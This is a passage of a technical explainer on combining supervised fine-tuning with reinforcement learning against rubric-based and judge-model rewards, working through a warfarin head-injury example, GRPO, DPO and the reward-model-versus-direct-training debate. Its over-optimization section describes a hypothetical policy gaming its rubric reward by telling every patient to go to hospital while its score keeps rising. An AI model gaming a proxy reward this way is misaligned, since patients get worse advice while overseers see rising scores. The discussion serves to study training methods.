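# Combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for tasks without verifiable answers

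## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do when no answer key exists?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting base model will continue any passage but won't reliably answer a question. Developers then make it useful mainly through two further training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example answers, or demonstrations, and train the model to give them a higher probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the well-rated answers more probable and the badly rated ones less so. The model being trained is usually called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing what to write next. An answer sampled from it during RL is called a rollout.

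Developers mostly use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The best way to combine them is easiest to study on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Essays, research plans and medical advice have no answer key, so their scores depend on somebody's judgement, and the effect of either method on the model is less obvious.

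### A question that no program can mark

Suppose a patient writes, "I am 71 and take warfarin, a blood thinner. I hit my head yesterday and now I have a headache. Can it wait until Monday?" A good reply tells the patient to go to an emergency department today and explains that warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely.

It takes a reader to tell whether the patient would come away knowing to go today, and why. Comparing the reply with a stored reference answer fails because two good replies may not have a sentence in common. Searching for the word "emergency" fails because "this is not an emergency" also contains it. A longer list of required and forbidden phrases would still misjudge some replies.

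Mathematics and programming tasks have a ground truth, so a program can check an answer and return a verifiable reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that this method is hard to apply directly to tasks without a clear ground truth.

A program has no such truth to check answers to the warfarin question against, but doctors can still write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good reply. During training, another language model, called the judge, normally checks the reply against each criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this substitute for automatic checks, which do not exist for open-ended medical and scientific questions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting rewards "semi-verifiable", which is perhaps a little generous, since each verdict on each criterion is still an opinion.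 *Autorubric* (2026) more precisely describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

Sometimes nobody can write down the criteria for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a preference, but few could state the rule behind it in a way that would also let someone choose between the next two poems. In such cases, a developer can collect only people's preferences.

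There is no sharp line between these situations. One rubric that Lambert reprints concerns a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its first criterion is that the response include exactly five, which a short program could almost check. Another is that the response convey intrigue and mystery, which no program could check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is mathematically just a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. That is correct, but it leaves open who or what decides whether the criterion holds, which is the difference between a unit test and a judge. A judged reward is a score that rests on the opinion of a person or a model, with no ground truth behind it.

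### What each method optimizes

SFT minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of such pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to $y$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens. A token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training concentrates on tokens to which the policy gives a low probability.

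SFT needs only prompts with answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to behavior cloning, an older method of training an agent to copy an expert, and find the same weaknesses in both. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Errors can also compound, because once the model's own output strays from the kind of text in the demonstrations, it must continue from text that SFT didn't train it to continue.

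RL maximizes something else:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The dataset now holds only prompts, and the policy writes the answers ($y\sim\pi_\theta$), so the scorer $r$ must be able to rate any answer the policy might write.

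The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, where the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model from which RL started. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto one high-scoring reply. Plesner and colleagues, however, run their rubric training with no effective KL penalty.

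Jiang and colleagues relate the two objectives by comparing their gradients. Both gradients contain $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more probable. SFT takes a step in this direction for every demonstration with the same weight, while RL does so for every rollout with a weight that depends on the score.

One can write SFT as a form of RL in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ if the rollout exactly matches the demonstration and zero otherwise. The less likely the current policy is to sample the demonstration, the larger the reward, by just enough to cancel the rarity. This is why SFT can teach an answer that the policy would almost never write. An ordinary score does not increase to compensate for an answer's rarity.

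Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy data. Answers from anywhere else are off-policy, whether they come from a doctor, another model, or a much older version of the same policy. As a first approximation, SFT uses off-policy data and RL uses on-policy data, but rejection sampling applies the SFT loss to on-policy data. Lambert describes it as sampling perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the model, keeping those that a reward model rates highest, and then running ordinary SFT on them. Most RL runs also use some slightly off-policy data, because they make several updates on one batch of rollouts and the policy changes with each update.

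### GRPO and DPO

The objective for RL does not specify how to turn scores into updates. Much of the work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs as follows:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for one prompt from the current policy. Gunjal and colleagues take 16.
2. Score each of them.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
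4. Raise the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move any token.
5. Add the KL penalty to the loss, if the recipe has one.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the policy will do on a given prompt, and compares each score with that prediction. GRPO compares each score with the group's average instead, so only relative scores within a group matter. If a judge marks every reply to a prompt half a point too low, the advantages don't change. But when all the rollouts in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then changes the parameters.

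Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts where scores hardly vary, and that a variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. With right-or-wrong scores, one reason to keep the division is that a lone success among many failures is worth reinforcing strongly. The case for keeping it looks weaker when a judge assigns the scores. If four rollouts score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, even though the 0.01 difference may well be noise.

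Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without both the scorer and the sampling loop. Its data are triples: a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalized objective above, whose exact solution is known:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales them so that they sum to 1. Solved for the reward, the same equation reads $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it vanishes from the difference between their rewards. If the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on that difference, the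 loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is short for $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In practice one computes how much more or less probable each answer has become since the reference model, subtracts, and adjusts the policy so that the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get the most weight.

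The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. A policy that doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one has the same loss as a policy that halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth. Lambert reports that it is common for both probabilities to fall, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. DPO is off-policy by default because the pairs are fixed before training starts. It does slightly worse than RL at learning from preferences in several comparisons, but Lambert still recommends that most practitioners begin with it because it is much simpler to run.

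### Where a judged score comes from

The oldest source of reward is a model trained on comparisons, in which people, or a model in their place, pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, an answer with reward $r_1$ beats one with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, so an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the other. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

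The absolute level of that number doesn't matter, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A reward model can score the goldfish poems, for which nobody could have written a rubric. But according to Gunjal and colleagues, it needs many comparisons and tends to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

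A capable language model can also act as a judge without being trained on comparisons. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues test, GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and the reply and returns an overall score from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. In another version, the judge also reads a reference answer. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and 16 rollouts in a group, some rollouts must tie, and GRPO cannot distinguish between them.

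Giving the judge a rubric breaks the overall verdict into smaller ones. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call the finest criteria atomic: each is a yes-or-no proposition, and the judge decides whether it holds rather than how good the reply is. Plesner and colleagues combine the verdicts by the rule that comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians:

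$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The verdict $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Faults have negative weights, so each one lowers the total. The score is 1 if a reply meets every positive criterion and commits no fault, and below zero if it commits faults and meets no positive criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each fault as something to avoid ("the response avoids misinformation"), give it a positive weight, and divide the total score by the sum of all the weights. They also try giving the judge the entire rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the judge. This method did somewhat better in their tests.

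Rubric-based rewards need criteria for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues have a strong model draft 7 to 20 of them from a reference answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict agrees with a recorded human or model preference. This method trains its rubrics on comparisons, so the sources of judged reward are less separate than their names suggest. All of these sources are also prone to error. Single judges, for instance, favor longer answers.

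### Four rollouts and one demonstration

Back to the patient on warfarin. Let the rubric have three criteria. Telling the patient to go to an emergency department today is worth 5. Explaining that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding is worth 3. Declaring a diagnosis that nobody can make from a message costs 2. The positive weights sum to 8. The policy writes four replies:

| Rollout | Content | Weights that apply | Score | GRPO advantage |
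|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go today, because warfarin makes a bleed more likely | 5, 3 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| B | Go today, with no reason given | 5 | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| C | Warfarin makes a bleed more likely, but this is only a concussion, so rest | 3, −2 | 0.125 | −0.78 |
| D | Rest, and ring your own doctor on Monday | none | 0 | −1.09 |

The mean score is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is about 0.40, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update makes A much more probable, B somewhat more probable, and C and D less probable. B's advantage is positive only because of the other replies' scores. In a group with three replies like A, B would have the lowest score and a negative advantage.

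Under the other convention, with "avoids an unfounded diagnosis" as a positive criterion of weight 2, the scores would be 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The advantages would be exactly the same, because the change applies the same scaling and shift to all four scores. The weights matter much more. If the explanation counted for 8 and the referral for 2, C would overtake B, and training would favor a reply that tells the patient to stay at home.

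Credit assignment within a rollout is crude because every token of A, including the greeting, gets the same advantage of 1.41. But the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the updates to a greeting that opens all four replies roughly cancel, while the words that only A and B contain become more likely overall. Over many prompts, a single score per reply can therefore reinforce the specific sentences that raised it.

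Suppose SFT trains on the same prompt with one demonstration by a doctor, which has the content of A in the doctor's own phrasing. SFT raises the probability of each token in that text, most strongly for tokens to which the policy had given low probability. Those tokens may be in the sentence about bleeding, but they may equally be in the doctor's habitual sign-off, "Take care now", and the loss treats both alike. The loss doesn't use the rubric or refer to B, C or D, and the probability of D falls only to the extent that D differs from the demonstration. If the doctor had been in a hurry and written B, worth 0.625, SFT would have copied it just as strongly.

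Other methods would use the four rollouts differently. Rejection sampling would keep only A and train on it as if it were a demonstration. DPO might use A as the preferred answer and D as the rejected one, but the data would record only that A was preferred, not by how much.

### Over-optimization

Training optimizes the rubric score, which is a proxy for what the patient needs. Suppose many training rubrics award points for urgent referral, because their writers naturally think of emergencies, and few deduct points for a needless one. A policy could then raise its average score by telling every patient to go to hospital, even those with minor injuries. As the policy moved in this direction, its advice would at first improve, because some patients who should go would now be told to. Later the advice would get worse while the score kept rising.

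Over-optimization begins when the judged reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy still gets high scores from the judge on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect real quality.

Detecting over-optimization takes a second measure. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then ran RL against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This probably understates the problem, since the check would miss any error common to both halves of the data. A KL penalty slows over-optimization by keeping the policy near text on which the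 score is still informative, but Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. SFT has no score to inflate, but it is limited by the quality of the demonstrations.

### Why RL depends on what the policy already produces

The formula for the best policy includes the reference model's probability as a factor. If an answer's probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the reward. If it is tiny, the reward must multiply it many times over to make the answer likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of a perfect reply relative to a worthless one rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a perfect reply that started one-millionth as likely as the worthless one ends up about seven-millionths as likely. A smaller $\beta$ allows far larger factors, but sampling then becomes the limit, because GRPO can reinforce only the rollouts it draws. A reply that the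 policy writes once in a thousand attempts will appear in about 1.6% of groups of 16.

The experiments on this point use verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right after it when always choosing the most probable token. The model from before RL solved all 29 at least once in 64 sampled tries per problem, and its success rate on a single try was 23.5%, so RL had made existing solutions more frequent. The 64-try result may slightly overstate the base model's ability, because a correct final number in one of 64 tries need not come from sound reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 tries each, and the RL model solved 19, none of which were among the ten the base model had missed.

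That does not always hold. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training, and *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that it did not test prolonged recipes, for which others make stronger claims. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys the dispute and concludes that RL sharpens what the model can already do and may unlock new behavior on tasks just beyond its competence. If the model never produces a correct answer, however, these algorithms have no signal to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new patterns of reasoning are the ones that return no reward, so the model first needs some structure from outside.

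A complete absence of signal should be rarer with a judge than with an answer key. Four poor replies to the patient will seldom tie exactly on a rubric with many criteria, so GRPO can favor the least poor one, and the next round starts from a slightly better policy. A series of such steps might take the policy some way from where it began, but it would be hard to measure how far. Counting solved problems requires ground truth, and the reply a judge rates best of 64 may only be the one that best suits the judge's quirks.

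Even without an answer key, GRPO gets no training signal from a criterion that no rollout meets. The criterion adds zero to every score in the group, so it has no effect when GRPO subtracts the mean. For example, if the policy never mentions bleeding, the rubric's line about bleeding doesn't affect training. SFT can raise the probability of the missing explanation on its first pass over a single demonstration that contains it.

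## Why use both, if the judge was trained on the same kind of data?

A developer with 90,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries could train the policy on them directly with DPO, or train a reward model on them and then run RL against its scores. The second method seems wasteful because the reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new summaries from the policy adds none either, because only the reward model judges them. Both are instances of the data processing inequality in information theory, by which processing data can lose information about its source but never add any.

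Yet training a reward model first and then using RL usually produces a better model than training directly on the data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that found this, and they try to explain why. Two familiar arguments for RL don't explain much of the advantage. One is that a robot learning by trial and error can practice recovering from its mistakes, but a language model ordinarily cannot take back a token. The other, the classical argument for learning a reward first, assumes that the reward model is much simpler than the policy, but developers often use a reward model at least as large as the policy.

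### Forward and reverse KL

The puzzle is clearer when both methods are written in terms of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of its two arguments. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)$, averages $\log(P/\pi)$ over answers from the target distribution $P$. It is large when the policy $\pi$ gives a low probability to answers the target often produces. Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)$, which is the form used in the KL penalty, averages $\log(\pi/P)$ over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy often produces answers the target rarely does.

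Suppose the target gives two good replies a probability of 49.5% each and a bad reply 1%. One policy gives all three equal probability. Another writes the first good reply 98% of the time and the others 1% each. The forward KL is 0.36 for the even policy and 1.59 for the concentrated one, so minimizing it selects the policy that writes the bad reply a third of the time over the one that almost never writes the second good reply. The reverse KL is 0.91 for the even policy and 0.63 for the concentrated one, so minimizing it selects the concentrated policy. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly would have zero divergence in both directions, so the choice of direction wouldn't matter.

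SFT minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrations to the policy, because the SFT loss is the part of that divergence that depends on the policy. Training a reward model on comparisons also minimizes a forward KL, but the model predicts which answer won. DPO does the same with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the reward. All three are maximum likelihood methods, which choose the model that makes the observed data most probable.

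RL minimizes a reverse KL. To show this, Swamy and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. The formula for the best policy then loses its reference-model factor, which leaves the target distribution $P_r(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)}/Z(x)$, and

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P_r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x) - r(x,y)\right] + \log Z(x)$$

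The last term doesn't depend on the policy. Minimizing the rest means maximizing the average reward plus the entropy, which is the RL objective. In geometric terms, RL projects the target onto the set of policies the network can represent.

### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. The argument has four steps:

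1. Any policy defines a reward, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log\pi(y\mid x)$. They call it a local reward model because it is a sum over tokens. An ordinary reward model, which scores the answer as a whole, is global.
2. Assume that global and local reward models can express exactly the same set of rewards.
3. Fit one of each to the same comparisons by maximum likelihood. The loss and the set of available functions are the same, so the best function is too. Call the fitted policy $\hat\pi$. The fitted global reward is then $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$.
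4. Run RL on $\hat r$. The target distribution is $e^{\log\hat\pi} = \hat\pi$. The network can already represent $\hat\pi$, so the reverse KL can reach zero, and RL returns $\hat\pi$.

The conclusion holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers. But it requires exact optimization at both stages, a unique best solution and no reference model. A companion theorem shows that RL with a reference model returns the DPO policy. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies that, among all conceivable policies, would best fit the comparisons.

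These theorems concern comparisons. For demonstrations, Swamy and colleagues analyze a variant of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a fresh sample from the policy as the rejected one. In the linear variant, the loss uses the difference between the two log-probability ratios directly, without the logistic function. Its gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term for the policy's own samples, and that term averages to zero:

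$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Pushing down every sample with equal weight has no net effect on average, just as giving every rollout the same score has none. The linear form of SPIN therefore has the same expected gradient as SFT, whatever the network can express, though any finite batch of samples adds noise. With a logistic function, the weight on each sample would depend on how the policy currently ranks it, so the effects would no longer cancel out.

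### Five explanations that did not suffice

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment to match the theorem's conditions as closely as they could. The task was to summarize forum posts in at most 53 tokens, with rewards from human comparisons. They started from Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, ran SFT on about 117,000 demonstrations, and trained both policies and reward models from the SFT checkpoints on about 93,000 comparisons.

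For the direct route, they ran ordinary DPO. For the detour, which they call online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both used the same optimizer and hyperparameters, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate at every comparison-set size tested. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. Online DPO also did better on the underlying training objective, the likelihood of the data plus the KL penalty, so its advantage was not just an artifact of evaluating with GPT-4o.

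They considered five explanations before their own:

| Proposed explanation | Test or argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy samples are valuable in themselves | All their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, which could in principle yield the best policy without sampling | Rejected by argument, not by experiment |
| Offline DPO fails to stay near the reference model | Used the same regularizer for both routes | The gap remained |
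| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Added prompts, nearly tripling the online training set | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on samples from the SFT policy, labeled by GPT-4o | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers | Compared global, local and DPO reward models built on the same network | Global models did best, but on familiar answers too, which the explanation leaves open |

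The case against on-policy samples is weaker than the others. In the experiment with GPT-4o labels, online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, since both methods trained on samples from the SFT policy and differed only in the source of the labels. But the result also means that once the offline data were on-policy, using the reward model gave no advantage until the policy changed and they drew new samples. On-policy sampling may still help apply existing preference information where the policy needs correcting, even though it adds no new information.

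The RL stage in these experiments was also a single round of sampling followed by DPO, unlike a long GRPO run. On-policy training may have other benefits that such a test can't detect. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) finds that among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy RL tends toward those closest in KL divergence to the original model.

### Judging as the simpler thing to learn

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is simpler than writing one (a generation-verification gap). Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, so a reward model may need less data than a policy of the same size. If people prefer some summaries to others for fairly simple reasons, their comparisons may be enough to learn those reasons but far too few to learn how to write. RL then searches only the policies that are best for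 some simple reward, while DPO must search all policies.

They support this with a theorem. If the RL step is exact and the resulting policy corresponds to a reward in the simple set, the two-stage route finds the most likely policy among those that are optimal for simple rewards. The theorem doesn't establish that human preferences are simple. In the version published at a conference in 2026, Swamy et al. say the benefit is that the two-stage route needs less data, so this advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

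A simple reward can require a complicated policy, even though each determines the other. A reward model only has to check whether a finished reply sends the patient on warfarin to an emergency department. A policy that has so far written "A headache after" must choose its next token by taking into account every way the reply could continue. Formally, it needs a score for each possible next token, equal to the logarithm of the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the ways of finishing the reply after that token. In reinforcement learning, this score is called a soft Q-function. Computing it from the reward is a hard RL problem, and DPO has to learn it directly from the comparisons.

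Swamy and colleagues checked whether judging summaries really was simpler by using reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several samples. Models much smaller than the policy did about as well as models of the same size, and much larger ones brought no discernible improvement. They then tried to close the gap in two ways:

- They cut the task to two-word summaries, so that the policy had almost nothing to plan. Online DPO now improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most.
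- They replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by this metric requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each change to the task had effects besides closing the gap. Twenty-five two-word summaries can't differ as much, so there is less to gain from ranking them. A reward model that must guess an unseen reference will probably rank badly, and RL should then fail regardless of why it usually works. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

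### An objection, and a case where the detour loses

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO policy can learn to judge answers without learning to write correct ones, which challenges part of the generation-verification account. A DPO policy can serve as a reward model through the ratio $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model. According to the account, this is because the policy must learn to write as well as judge. The proof shows that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, a one-in-a-billion chance becomes less than three in a billion.

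They confirmed this on a task with verifiable answers, finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A one-billion-parameter policy trained on comparisons told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on test graphs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy didn't produce any valid routes itself.

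Razin and colleagues blame sensitivity to wording instead. They trained models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. When they paraphrased the replies, separate reward models still ranked all of them correctly, while policies used as reward models ranked only about 2% correctly. Training that makes one sentence more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely. New summaries largely reword familiar kinds of content, so this sensitivity could explain at least part of the accuracy gap that Swamy and colleagues measured. Even so, a judge that generalizes across wordings can give RL better guidance than the policy could extract from the comparisons, and the graph experiment shows that a policy can learn to rank answers well without learning to write good ones.

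Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the theorem's assumption of equal expressiveness fails. With unlimited data, the result depends on which model is too weak:

- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the ideal policy, RL finds the best available policy and DPO may not.
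- If the policy network is adequate but the reward model isn't, DPO finds the ideal policy and RL may not.
- If both are too weak, either route can win.

Experiments on safety preferences tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another learned model as the true reward. RL did better than DPO with an accurate reward and a partly frozen policy, while DPO did better when only the last layers of the reward model were trained. The models are small and the "true" reward is itself a model's score, but the results matched the theory.

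Shi and colleagues find that reward learning has an advantage over DPO when data is limited, even if both models are adequate. In a simplified two-token task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons is of order $(k\log d)/n$, while DPO's is of order $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. The reward model's rate assumes a method restricted to $k$ features, and the guarantee for a computationally efficient method is weaker. Still, in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward learning ranked answers better than DPO as data became scarcer.

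A separate reward model helps when it can learn from few examples what people want, and hurts when it leaves out something that matters. A simple reward may miss little when the task is writing a summary. But a reward model for medical advice that learned from the comparisons only to favor thorough, polite answers would be easy to train, and optimizing for it would be dangerous.

### Is judging easier on tasks without an answer key?

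*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap in short fiction, defined as the average quality of the answer a model selects from $N$ of its own samples minus the average quality of a single sample. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote several stories per prompt, compared them in pairs, and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single samples more than half the time from $N = 2$ onward. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

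This is weaker evidence than Swamy and colleagues need. Choosing among several samples beats taking a single one whenever the model chooses somewhat better than at random, so the result doesn't show that judging is simpler to learn than writing. The measurement also treats GPT-5.2's judgments as correct.

The same paper did show that RL can exploit the gap. The judge was a frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model, with a new rubric criterion added every 100 training steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, with 13 general criteria, the score improved by 14.6%. When GPT-5.2 judged the fiction, the win rate over the untrained model rose from 54.6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 75.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which is consistent with larger models having a larger gap to exploit.

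The gap can stop helping, however. With training on one criterion alone, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

The data processing inequality is also less of a limit here than in the summarization puzzle, because the judge in these experiments had learned from a vast body of text rather than one set of comparisons, and the criteria added information about what makes a story or a medical answer good. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the added information comes from scientific papers. A language model extracts research goals and matching rubrics from the papers, and a frozen copy of the initial policy grades research plans against the rubrics. An RL stage of this kind can teach the policy something that neither its demonstrations nor any comparisons contained.

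Whether judging an answer is easier than writing one depends on what knowledge the judging requires. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates three gaps: a factual gap between recalling something and recognizing it, as with a name on a list; a computational gap between finding a solution and checking it; and an aesthetic gap between appreciating Shakespeare and writing like him. Stories mostly involve the aesthetic gap, and medical advice often involves the factual one. Checking whether a reply mentions bleeding takes little knowledge if the rubric lists it. Without that rubric item, the judge has to recall bleeding unprompted to catch its omission from a confident reply, which is much closer to writing the reply.

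*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that somebody has to write the standard used to check an answer, and that listing everything an acceptable answer may contain is itself a generation task. The usual finding that verification is easier compares writing a solution with checking it against a standard that is already given. The paper also discusses an opposite result from software testing, where language models were better at writing the rules that decide whether a test passes than at telling which such rules were correct. A rubric written by a model may therefore share the policy's blind spots, and RL against it would not correct them.

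A model that writes good answers is not necessarily a good judge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between how well language models answer questions and how well they judge answers under standard prompting, while *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites evidence that more capable models tend to be better judges. Both papers compare models with one another, so neither settles whether judging is easier than answering for a given model. The term "generation-verification gap" can also mislead. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), it means the share of questions for which a model produces a correct answer but the verifier fails to select it, so a large gap there means that judging is the bottleneck.

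If the explanation is right, an RL stage should add most when answers are long, comparisons are scarce and a judge can assess quality with a few reliable checks. Advice, reports and research plans with expert-written rubrics seem to fit. An RL stage should add little when the output is a short label or title, or when judging an answer requires the same knowledge that the model lacked when writing it. Apart from the two-word summaries, these predictions are largely untested on judged tasks.

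### SFT as learning a reward

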